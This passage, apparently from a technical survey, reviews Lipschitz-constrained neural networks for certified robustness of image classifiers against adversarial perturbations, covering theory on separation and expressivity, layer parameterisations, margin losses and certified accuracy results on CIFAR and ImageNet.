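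The formula does not give the largest possible certificates. At x = 0 its score is 1.5, whereas the signed distance to the boundary is 2. Béthune and colleagues prove that, among classifiers with the highest achievable accuracy, the signed distance to their decision boundary gives the best certificates. Nobody can write this score down for real data, because that boundary is unknown.

### The same construction for general costs

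The distance formula relies on the triangle inequality, which a general cost can violate. The chain cost c*, the cheapest total over all sequences of moves, always obeys it. Assume that costs are never negative and that leaving an input unchanged costs nothing. Let A(x) be the lowest chain cost of turning x into some negative input, and B(x) the lowest chain cost of reaching x from some positive input. Then

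h(x) = ½·( A(x) − B(x) )

is 1-Lipschitz with respect to c. One way to turn x into a negative input is to go through y, so A(x) ≤ c*(x, y) + A(y). Likewise B(y) ≤ B(x) + c*(x, y). Adding the two inequalities and halving gives h(x) − h(y) ≤ c*(x, y) ≤ c(x, y). Where A or B is infinite, a cap at some large number keeps the score finite without breaking the condition.

Let S be the lowest chain cost from any positive input to any negative one. The score is at least S/2 on the positives and at most −S/2 on the negatives. If a spammer must replace at least seven words to turn any spam message into a legitimate one, and changing capitalization has zero cost, S is 7. The certified radius is then at least 3.5, which covers three replaced words. For a directed cost, the radius of a negative input is again measured by the cost of the reverse move.

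A Lipschitz score can separate the classes by a fixed amount only if S is positive, because h(x) − h(y) is at most K·c*(x, y). If the cost is the squared distance and the adversary can submit every input in the gap between the classes, S is zero however wide the gap is. For a general cost, a designer therefore has to check the separation in the chain cost, because a large direct cost between the classes does not guarantee that S is positive.

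### Separation and slopes in image data

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four image collections. They computed the ℓ∞ distance from every training image to the nearest training image with a different label. A classifier can be both accurate and robust on these images if the smallest distance exceeds twice the adversary's budget. The researchers repeated the measurement with randomly assigned labels.

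| Data set | Twice the usual budget | Closest pair, true labels | Closest pair, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from some of ImageNet's classes. The figures for true labels exclude a few faulty examples, such as identical pictures with different labels. Yang and colleagues removed three of SVHN's 73,257 images. Test images were slightly further from training images of other classes than training images of different classes were from one another. With true labels, all four collections pass the test.

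They then measured the slopes of trained networks near the test images. For each image, ten gradient steps searched within the budget for the largest total change in the scores relative to the change in the image, and the published figure is the average of these ratios. As with any search, the result can be too low. For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, some of the results were:

| Training method | Accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Average local slope |
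|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 |
| TRADES, low weight | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28.0 |
| TRADES, high weight | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.1 |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's outputs for an image and for its perturbed copy. The most robust networks had gentle slopes, but slope alone does not explain their robustness. The gradient penalty and the low-weight version of TRADES produced almost the same slope, yet their attacked accuracies differed by a factor of two. A gentle slope protects an image only if the margin is large enough. Too much smoothing can also lower accuracy, with or without an attack. In a small MNIST network, doubling the TRADES weight reduced the slope from 7.8 to 2.9, but accuracy fell from 99.0% to 97.5% and attacked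 accuracy from 96.7% to 93.7%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods, which either fail to produce gentle slopes or generalize badly, and not from the task itself. Adversarial training reached 93% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 44% on the test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the test figure for high-weight TRADES from 48.6% to 52.3%, but it did not help plain adversarial training, which went from 43.5% to 43.1%. They also trained a network of standard design with access to the test images and their labels, and it reached 100% accuracy and 99.99% under attack. Such a network can therefore fit those images robustly, at least against the attack used, but this does not show that it would be robust on images it had not seen.

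### Separated data and separated classes

Yang and colleagues prove their theorem for whole classes but measure only finite samples. They acknowledge the difference and argue that close pairs across classes must at least be rare, since they found none between the test and training sets. Their experiment with random labels shows that separation in a sample can imply little about the classes. Randomly labelled CIFAR-10 is also separated, since its closest pair of images with different labels is 0.125 apart and the required distance is 0.062. The distance formula therefore gives a robust and perfectly accurate score for those images too, although no classifier can predict random labels of new images better than chance. The average distance to the nearest image with another label was 0.479 with true labels and 0.476 with random ones, so most of the separation in CIFAR-10 reflects how far apart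 photographs are in ℓ∞, whatever their labels.

A robust classifier may not be learnable even when the classes are completely separated. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) proves this with an artificial problem whose number of coordinates grows with the training set. For 50,000 examples, it has 23 coordinates. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary table assigns a label to each of the roughly 4.2 million combinations. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a small number δ, so a classifier that uses only its sign is always correct on unperturbed inputs. An adversary with a budget of δ can set that coordinate to zero. The classifier then needs the table, but 50,000 examples reveal at most 1.2% of it. Averaged over all possible tables, every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51%. Yet inputs with different labels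 are at least 2 apart, so the distance formula gives a 1-Lipschitz score with a certified radius of 1.

CIFAR-10 shares some of this structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, which left about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on the remainder still classified about 85% of test images correctly. A robust classifier can make little use of such faint features, because a small perturbation can overwrite them. In another experiment, 1-Lipschitz networks fitted the original training images robustly but did much worse on test images. One of these networks had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images at a Euclidean radius of 1.

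Both groups attribute the difficulty to generalization. The artificial problem shows that better training methods may not be enough, since on some data every method fails without far more examples. It does not settle whether photographs are that kind of data. People recognize photographs accurately and are not misled by tiny changes, so a good classifier exists, but we can't infer from this how many examples a network would need to find it.

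### How the loss sets the balance

A learner restricted to 1-Lipschitz scores still has to choose among them, and Béthune and colleagues show that the loss decides which one it prefers. They add a temperature τ to the logistic loss:

ln(1 + e^(−τ·t·h(x))),

where t is the label, +1 or −1. Multiplying the score by τ is equivalent to allowing a Lipschitz constant of τ. For small τ the loss is close to ln 2 − τ·t·h(x)/2, so training maximizes the average of t·h(x). With equally frequent classes, this is the score that attains the 1-Wasserstein distance in its dual form. It has the largest average certificate, if certificates of misclassified inputs count as negative, but it can be a poor classifier.

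An example with four points on a line shows why. Let 51% of the negatives be at 0 and 49% at 2, and let 49% of the positives be at 1 and 51% at 3. A zigzag score that is −½ at 0 and 2 and +½ at 1 and 3 has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere between the points and classifies every point correctly. Its average over the positives exceeds its average over the negatives by 1. For the straight score h(x) = x, the difference is 2.02 − 0.98 = 1.04, so a learner with a very low temperature chooses it over the zigzag. But the straight score mislabels at least 24.5% of the inputs at any threshold. With a longer alternating row of points, the error can come arbitrarily close to one half, in line with a proposition of Béthune and colleagues.

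At high temperatures, errors dominate the loss, so the zigzag has the lower loss. They therefore partly attribute the reputation of Lipschitz networks as inaccurate to the usual setting of τ = 1. After tuning the loss, they obtained 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz network. But a high temperature also makes the network behave like an unconstrained one, including a tendency to overfit. Adjusting τ only moves a network along the trade-off between accuracy and certificates.

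### Equilibria when the adversary pays a transport cost

*On a Class of Adversarial Classification Problems which admit a Continuous Solution* (Carlier and Sylvestre, 2025) gives conditions under which a continuous classifier is an optimal defence against an adversary, even when discontinuous classifiers are allowed. In the paper's game, the adversary has no fixed budget and may turn any input x of class i into any z. Its payoff is the classifier's loss at z minus a cost cᵢ(x, z), averaged over the data. The classifier tries to make the adversary's best payoff small. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own.

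The inputs must form a compact metric space, such as the set of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The two losses must be convex and non-negative, and leaving an input unchanged must cost nothing. An equilibrium with a continuous score exists if, in addition,

- both costs are continuous,
- the loss on positives never rises as the score rises, and the loss on negatives never falls,
- each loss grows without limit as the score becomes more and more wrong.

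The data distribution can be anything. For a Lipschitz score, one of the two costs must also be Lipschitz, and the loss for that class must be either strictly monotone, like the logistic loss, or the hinge loss max(0, 1 − t·h).

The proof transfers the regularity of the cost to the score. Let φ(x) be the adversary's best payoff from a positive input x. The loss on positives at z is at most φ(x) + c(x, z), because otherwise moving x to z would give the adversary a payoff above φ(x). The smallest of these bounds over all x changes with z no faster than the cost does. The classifier can choose the score whose loss equals this smallest bound, and that score is Lipschitz if the loss has a Lipschitz inverse. The inverse of the squared hinge loss behaves like a square root near zero, so for that loss the proof gives only Hölder continuity.

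"Lipschitz" here refers to the metric of the input space, not to the adversary's cost. For example, if the cost is the squared distance, only constant scores are Lipschitz with respect to the cost on a connected domain. But the squared distance is itself a Lipschitz function on a compact space, so it satisfies the theorem's conditions, and the game has an equilibrium with a score that is Lipschitz in the input metric. The theorem does not bound the Lipschitz constant or imply that the equilibrium classifier is accurate. If the cost of attacks is low, the best score may be nearly constant.

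The conditions exclude the ball cost of adversarial training, which jumps from zero to infinity at the edge of the budget. For fixed budgets, *On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2023) proves that an optimal classifier exists when the objective is the error rate. The paper shows only that this classifier is Borel measurable, a weak condition that allows it to be discontinuous everywhere.

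### Why ReLU networks lose slope

A suitable function is useful to a designer only if a network can represent it with a known Lipschitz bound. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, show that this can be impossible even for |x| when the bound is the product of the layer bounds. The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, and a network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In the ℓ∞ norm, the first layer has norm 1, but the second adds two numbers and has norm 2, so the product is 2.

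No other arrangement of ReLU layers does better. For a function on a line, the proof adds the total change in slope to the absolute slopes at the two far ends. The input x has a slope of 1 everywhere, so its sum is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Applying ReLU never increases this sum. For example, ReLU(x) has one slope change of 1 and end slopes of 0 and 1, so its sum is also 2. A linear layer multiplies the sum by at most its norm, so a network with product bound k has a sum of at most 2k. For |x| the sum is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so k must be at least 2, and forcing the product down to 1 would flatten |x| to |x|/2. A zigzag with n turns and slopes of 1 and −1 has a sum of 2n + 2, so it needs a bound of at least n + 1. With nine turns, the certificates computed from the product are at most a tenth of what the true constant would give.

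Huster and colleagues extend the limit to the Euclidean norm by wrongly claiming that a matrix's largest singular value never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. A layer that copies one number twice has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and a largest singular value of √2. By a separate argument, a network whose layers' largest singular values multiply to exactly 1 still cannot compute |x|. A slope of 1 or −1 requires every layer to pass on the full length of a change, which ReLU does only if it sets none of the changing coordinates to zero. If this holds on both sides of x = 0, ReLU has no effect on those coordinates anywhere, and the network computes a straight line.

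Huster and colleagues saw the loss when they trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on MNIST and penalized the product of its layer norms. A moderate penalty enlarged the certified region, but a stronger one lowered accuracy and eventually stopped helping, on both training and test images. The data would have allowed a much larger certified region. In Euclidean distance, 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class, so the distance formula would certify them up to a radius of about 2.29, sixteen times the common test radius of 0.141.

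A sharper bound treats two layers together and takes the worst case over which hidden units are active. It gives the correct Lipschitz constant of 1 for |x|, but it also includes combinations of active units that can never occur, and it becomes arbitrarily loose for functions that oscillate.

### Sorting and residual layers

*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) replaces ReLU with an activation that divides a layer's outputs into groups and sorts each group, so that a pair (a, b) becomes (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Sorting keeps every value and never moves two vectors further apart. A network with this activation can represent the absolute value using only layers of Euclidean norm 1. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the last layer subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

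Sorting networks can also approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz score on a compact set. The proof needs two properties. For any two inputs and any two values that the Lipschitz condition allows there, some network must take those values. The networks must also be able to represent the pointwise maximum and minimum of any two of their scores. To approximate a target f, the proof fixes an input x and chooses, for each other input y, a score that agrees with f at x and y. The minimum of finitely many of these scores stays below f plus a small error everywhere and still equals f at x. The maximum of finitely many such minima, for different x, is then close to f everywhere.

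Running two networks side by side and sorting their outputs gives their maximum. This does not increase the Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞, but in the Euclidean norm, feeding the same input to two networks stretches differences by a factor of √2. The theorem avoids this problem by using mixed constraints, which Béthune and colleagues set out. Every row of the first weight matrix has Euclidean length at most 1, and in every later matrix the absolute values in each row sum to at most 1. Most Euclidean networks use orthogonal matrices instead, which can break the second rule. For example, the absolute values in each row of a 45-degree rotation matrix sum to about 1.41. Brau and colleagues therefore caution that the result does not carry over directly to the networks used for Euclidean certificates.

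ReLU is not the obstacle in every architecture. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study residual layers, which add a correction to their input:

x ↦ x − τ·Wᵀ·ReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²,

where Wᵀ is the transpose of W, and ‖W‖ its largest singular value. Such a layer is always 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm. With a single input, W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2 it computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which is −|x|. For a pair of inputs (f, g), W = (−1, 1)/√2 and τ = 2 give (max(f, g), min(f, g)), so a residual layer with one ReLU can sort.

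Murari and colleagues prove that these networks, given enough width and depth, can approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz score on a compact set and can exactly represent any such score made of finitely many affine pieces. This theorem does not limit the norm of the first linear map. It requires only that the whole network be 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce in training. A second theorem avoids this difficulty by placing norm-constrained linear maps between the residual layers, and it needs only a fixed width.

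A classifier with several classes outputs a list of scores. Murari and colleagues announce an extension to lists, while Brau and colleagues describe the general case as unknown. A designer can avoid the issue by using a separate network for each class, but the difference between two 1-Lipschitz scores is 2-Lipschitz, so the certified radius shrinks from the margin divided by √2 to the margin divided by 2.

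### Maxima in the ℓ∞ norm

For ℓ∞ the choice of activation matters more. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that norm-constrained networks whose activations act on one number at a time lack expressive power even with two inputs, whatever 1-Lipschitz activation they use. For example, they cannot closely approximate max(x₁, x₂), which rises by 1 from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and by 1 from (0, 0) to (0, 1), a total of 2. In the first linear layer, the absolute changes in any unit over these two moves sum to at most 1, because the absolute weights in a row sum to at most 1. An activation that acts on one number at a time cannot enlarge either change, and later layers only average such changes. The network's output therefore changes by at most 1 in total, so it must differ from max(x₁, x₂) by at least ¼ at one of the three points.

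This shrinks the certificates. Suppose the origin is negative and the d points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0 are positive. The classes are 1 apart in ℓ∞, so a certified radius of ½ is possible, and the score max(x₁, …, x_d) − ½ achieves it. In a network of the restricted kind, the increases in score from the origin to the d positive points sum to at most 1. At least one increase is therefore at most 1/d, so the smallest certified radius is at most 1/(2d), or about 0.0006 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Networks with sorting activations are not subject to this limit because these activations compare several numbers at once.

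### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Approximation theorems allow networks of any size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, bound the size from below. For n training examples with d coordinates each and a model with p parameters, they prove that fitting the labels better than their noise level requires, up to constants and logarithms,

Lipschitz constant ≥ √(n·d/p).

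The theorem assumes that the labels contain real noise, that the weights are bounded, and that the model's output changes at a controlled rate as the weights vary. The inputs must come from a mixture of not too many distributions that satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every Lipschitz function is nearly constant on most of such a distribution. High-dimensional Gaussians have this property. The inputs are scaled so that a typical one has length about 1.

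By isoperimetry, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits n noisy labels with probability only about e^(−nd/L²). At a given precision, a model with p parameters can represent about e^p essentially different functions, again ignoring logarithms. We can expect one of them to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which is the stated bound.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so n·d is about 154 million. If the assumptions held, a model with a million parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of about 12, and a constant near 1 would take about 154 million parameters. The distance formula from the start of this section stores every training image, exactly n·d numbers, and no model can be much smaller and equally smooth on data that meet the assumptions. Photographs probably require fewer parameters than these estimates, because their pixels are strongly correlated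 and their labels contain little noise.

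## Training experiments with norm constraints

Even if a network can represent a smooth and accurate score, training still has to find it. Researchers have imposed the Lipschitz limit in the loss, in the layers, and in the step that updates the weights. Most aim for a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the Euclidean norm, because composing any number of layers with constant 1 gives a network with constant at most 1. Radii below are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

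A layer that multiplies its input by a square matrix W preserves every distance if W is orthogonal (WᵀW = I, the identity matrix). Luo and colleagues give a short proof: ‖W(x − y)‖² = (x − y)ᵀWᵀW(x − y) = ‖x − y‖². Capping the largest singular value of W at 1 would also give a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the other singular values could then be small. Thirty layers that each shrink a difference by 10% leave only 4% of it, and the margins and training gradients shrink too. For this reason *LipSSD* (2026), which extends 1-Lipschitz layers from classification to object detection, keeps all the singular values close to 1.

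### A penalty on the weights

The Parseval networks of Cisse and colleagues put the constraint in the loss. For each weight matrix they add the penalty

(β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖²_F,

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and β sets the strength. The penalty is zero only if W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues show that, with the right step size, a gradient step on this penalty replaces W by W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), which is also one step of a classical orthogonalisation algorithm from 1971. Each singular value s becomes s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 goes to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four steps.

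Minimizing the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality, and only a few of these corrections are practical after each update, so the matrices end up approximately orthogonal. If every layer has a constant of 1.02, the bound for fifty layers is 2.7, and every certified radius shrinks by that factor. Cisse and colleagues reported state-of-the-art accuracy on unperturbed images, faster training, and notable gains on adversarial examples.

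### Layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

A parameterisation computes W from free parameters by a formula that returns a matrix with constant at most 1 for any values of those parameters. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V holds the free parameters and has fewer columns than rows. Let V be the single column (1, 2). Then VᵀV = 5, and W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). Each row has length 1 and their product is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so W is orthogonal. It turns the difference (3, 4), which has length 5, into (−1.4, −4.8), which also has length 5. Training can change the 1 and the 2 to any other numbers, except two zeros, and W stays orthogonal.

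The formula does not produce every orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, a V with a single column always gives a reflection, so the formula cannot produce a rotation by 30 degrees, for example. Two reflections in a row make a rotation, so a deep network can recover much of what a single layer lacks. A square V would be useless because the formula would then give −I for any V.

Convolutional layers need an extra step, since an orthogonal kernel does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. Lai and colleagues apply a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, and then apply their formula at every frequency. The resulting network, BRONet, needs arithmetic with complex numbers throughout, which takes more memory and time.

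Other parameterisations drop exact orthogonality. In 2022 Prach and Lampert introduced AOL, the "almost-orthogonal layer", which rescales the columns of a free matrix θ:

W = θD^(−½),

where D is diagonal and its i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. If θ has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), then θᵀθ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the entries of D are 2 and 3. Dividing the columns of θ by √2 and √3 gives a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.41. It respects the limit but shrinks some differences. After training, such layers tend to be nearly orthogonal anyway.

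### Steps along the orthogonal matrices

The third method starts from orthogonal weights and changes the update so that they stay orthogonal. With step size α and gradient G of the loss with respect to W, the new matrix is

W·exp(−αA), where A = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW).

Here exp(M) is the matrix exponential I + M + M²/2 + …, which is orthogonal whenever Mᵀ = −M, as is the case for A.

In two dimensions the exponential is a rotation. For example, if −αA has the rows (0, −0.1) and (0.1, 0), its exponential rotates vectors by 0.1 radians and preserves their lengths. A plain gradient step would instead multiply by I − αA, which stretches every vector by about 0.5%. A thousand such steps would stretch a vector 145-fold.

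Exponentials of large matrices take a lot of computation. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) observe that large networks train with small steps, for which the first few terms of the exponential's series are accurate enough. For a rotation by 0.03 radians, stopping after the M²/2 term lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million. Over 100,000 steps this could still add up to 1%, so they replace every W with the nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of each pass through the training data.

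This method works for matrices but not directly for convolution kernels. Brau and colleagues know of no update that changes a kernel while keeping its convolution 1-Lipschitz, and LipNeXt avoids the problem by using no convolutions.

### Losses that reward margin

A known Lipschitz constant is of little use if the margins are close to zero. Prach and Lampert trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 with two settings of the same loss. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images) and 0.0% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. The other gave 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy at the same radius. Their loss divides the scores by their own standard deviation plus a constant. When the constant is zero, doubling all the scores doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't push the margins to grow. A constant of 0.1 was enough to make larger margins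 lower the loss.

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* that the usual cross-entropy loss rewards a gap between scores, which a network without a Lipschitz limit can also produce by changing its scores rapidly near the decision boundary. They add a penalty on small certified radii. This requires a tight bound on the Lipschitz constant, because a bound that is too high would make training flatten the network more than necessary.

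Fazlyab and colleagues derive their bound from the identity ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. For example, the layer x − 2·ReLU(x) has Lipschitz constant 1, but adding the constants of its two parts gives a bound of 1 + 2 = 3. Substituting the identity first cancels the linear terms and leaves −|x|, so the bound is 1. They prove that their bound is never worse than the usual one.

For 1-Lipschitz networks, a common choice is cross-entropy with two changes. Training subtracts an offset from the correct class's score and then divides all the scores by a temperature T. A typical offset is the margin that the desired certificate requires, about 0.20 for a radius of 36/255. A correctly classified image with exactly that margin then counts as a tie, and training keeps pushing. The temperature compensates for the small scores of such networks. If the correct class leads nine tied rivals by 0.2, cross-entropy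 with T = 1 and no offset assigns it a probability of only 12%, barely better than a guess. Dividing by a small T magnifies the lead. (Béthune and colleagues multiply by their temperature, so their τ corresponds to 1/T.)

Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network has limited capacity and cannot give every image a large margin. Their "logit annealing" loss therefore multiplies the cross-entropy by a power of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class after the offset, so that images with large margins contribute little. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius rose from 0.258 with ordinary cross-entropy to 0.284 with logit annealing.

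Their theoretical case for limited capacity is weak. It bounds the network's complexity by a quantity proportional to the average length of an input. An image with 3,072 values near one half has length about 28, which makes their lower bound on the training loss negative and therefore uninformative. Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz networks also fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly, which is further evidence against limited capacity. The loss may help for some other reason. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it raised the certified accuracy of an existing network from 35.3% to 36.6%. A new pooling step and the BRO layers then added half a percentage point each.

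### A transport loss with a hinge

Serrurier and colleagues derived a margin loss from optimal transport. For a 1-Lipschitz score f, a label t of +1 or −1 and a target margin m, they minimise

E_N[f] − E_P[f] + λ·E[ max(0, m − t·f) ].

The first two terms, the transport terms, push the average scores of the negatives N and the positives P apart. On their own they can produce a bad classifier, as they did on two interlocking crescents of points that a curve separates easily. The last term, the hinge, penalises inputs on the wrong side of the boundary or with a margin below m.

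On the four points from the previous section, the transport terms alone rank the straight score above the accurate zigzag, by 1.04 to 1.00. Adding the hinge term with m = ½ reverses this ranking for any λ above about 0.08, because the zigzag has no hinge penalty and the straight score has a penalty of at least 0.49 wherever its threshold lies. The experiments used λ = 50.

In one of these experiments, networks had to detect eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities. The attacks were projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps, and an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner (CW). The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the Euclidean budget after each attack's name.

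| Training | No attack | PGD, 2 | PGD, 5 | CW, 2 | CW, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 98.0 | 82.0 | 61.4 | 32.1 | 13.2 |
| 1-Lipschitz, cross-entropy | 94.5 | 84.2 | 48.0 | 79.0 | 32.8 |
| 1-Lipschitz, hinge only | 97.2 | 88.7 | 34.9 | 80.8 | 29.5 |
| 1-Lipschitz, transport and hinge | 96.1 | 88.8 | 69.8 | 88.6 | 56.4 |

The transport terms made little difference against PGD at the small budget but doubled the hinge network's accuracy at the large one. A network modelled on the Parseval design, with ReLU activations and cross-entropy, did not converge on this task.

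These accuracies were measured under attacks that could have been stronger. A single gradient step with a budget of 5 reduced the transport network's accuracy to 64.0%, while PGD, which takes many steps, reduced it only to 69.8%, so PGD missed perturbations that the single step found. Serrurier and colleagues also concede that their constant for convolutional layers is not a strict upper bound. Their networks were therefore only approximately 1-Lipschitz, and the accuracies do not certify robustness.

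### How LipNeXt works

LipNeXt treats an image as a grid of positions, each holding a list of numbers, the channels. One block turns the grid X into

σ( M·Rᵀ·S(R(X + p)) + b ).

R and M are orthogonal matrices that act on the channels at each position. S shifts some channels to a neighbouring position, p and b are learned constants, and σ is the activation. The block is 1-Lipschitz because the constants cancel when we subtract the outputs for two images, the matrices and the shift preserve lengths, and σ never increases a difference.

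Only the shift exchanges information between positions. It moves one sixteenth of the channels in each of four directions, wrapping around at the edges, and leaves the other three quarters in place. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.0% with this shift, 62.2% with no shift, and 79.0% with all channels shifted. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel destroys information about where features were. The learned constant p, which differs by position, adds such information and raised certified accuracy by about one point.

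LipNeXt justifies the shift with the theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The printed proof treats an inequality as an equality, and the theorem fails when the kernel is as wide as the image. For example, on a row of three pixels, the kernel (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) preserves every length. The theorem is true for kernels no wider than about half the image, which covers normal practice. LipNeXt's guarantee does not depend on the theorem, because a shift plainly preserves lengths.

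The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Absolute values can sort when combined with rotations. For example, rotating the pair (1, 3) by 45 degrees gives (−2, 4)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first entry gives (2, 4)/√2, and rotating back gives (3, 1), the pair in descending order. The activation therefore keeps the expressive power of sorting, which ReLU lacks in such networks, and it runs faster on graphics processors.

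### Certified accuracy on three image collections

Hu and colleagues compared networks trained without generated images. The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at two radii, in per cent.

| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 clean | 36/255 | 108/255 | CIFAR-100 clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 43.7 | 33.7 | 20.7 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 | 54.3 | 40.2 | 20.3 |
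| LipNeXt, small | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 | 53.3 | 41.3 | 21.8 |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 22.2 |

LipNeXt and BRONet perform similarly at the small radius when they are about the same size, but LipNeXt leads by 3.4 points at the large radius on CIFAR-10. The large network's advantage over the small one is mostly in clean accuracy and at the small radius. At 108/255 on CIFAR-10, the large network does worse than the small one.

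AOL has the best certified accuracy at 108/255 on CIFAR-10 and the worst clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy at that radius is 23 points below its clean accuracy, while the gap for the large LipNeXt is 42 points. At 72/255 the small LipNeXt is still ahead of AOL, with 59.2% against 56.4%, so AOL is the better choice only for someone who needs the larger radius. The layer may not be the cause, because Brau and colleagues attribute the same trade-off to the loss, where a higher temperature T raises certified accuracy at large radii and lowers clean accuracy.

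On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. A second network of the same size, trained for a certified radius of 1, reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius. The certified perturbations are very small. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. A change of length 36/255 spread evenly over these values alters each by less than a tenth of a brightness level, and a change of length 1 alters each by about two thirds of a level.

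BRONet had reached 49.3% clean accuracy and 37.6% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 with 86 million parameters. LipNeXt gained 3.6 points of certified accuracy with 23 times as many parameters. At radius 1 the gain was larger, from 14.2% to 22.4%, but the earlier figure comes from LiResNet, an older design with 51 million parameters. These comparisons do not separate the effect of the design from that of the size, though the design does make the larger size practical. On equal hardware, a pass through ImageNet took 17.8 minutes for the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet. LipNeXt trains in 16-bit arithmetic, which BRONet cannot fully use because of its Fourier transforms.

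Hu and colleagues also varied the network's size while keeping its design fixed, on 400 of the ImageNet classes and at radius 1. Each doubling of the width, which roughly quadruples the number of parameters, added between three and four points of certified accuracy, raising it from 22.9% to 26.2% and then to 30.0%. On this evidence, the gains from width had not yet levelled off. Depth helped less. Going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 128 layers gave only 26.8%.

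### What more images add

On CIFAR-10, making LipNeXt even larger raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, because the training set was too small. A common remedy is to add artificial images from a diffusion model, which learns to generate pictures resembling its training data. With these added images, a LipNeXt of 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255. On CIFAR-100, it reached 63.6% clean and 55.2% certified accuracy.

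Lai and colleagues found that adding four million generated images to BRONet's training data raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.6% to 78.3%. One million raised it from 40.2% to 49.1% on CIFAR-100, and two million raised it from 37.6% to 40.7% on ImageNet. BRONet's ImageNet accuracy is then within half a percentage point of LipNeXt's, which has two billion parameters and used no generated images on that dataset.

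The choice of layer mattered much less. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of Lipschitz layer into otherwise similar networks and trained them on CIFAR-10 with the generated images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. The lowest figure came from a type of layer that used so much memory that the network could include only two of them. Layers regularized with a penalty on their Lipschitz bound came within 0.2 points of the best.

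Prach and Lampert estimated how much additional real images improve certified accuracy by training on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes while holding total computation constant. Certified accuracy rose by about five percentage points each time the amount of data doubled. More computation on the same images helped far less. A plain fully connected network did about as well as a convolutional one.

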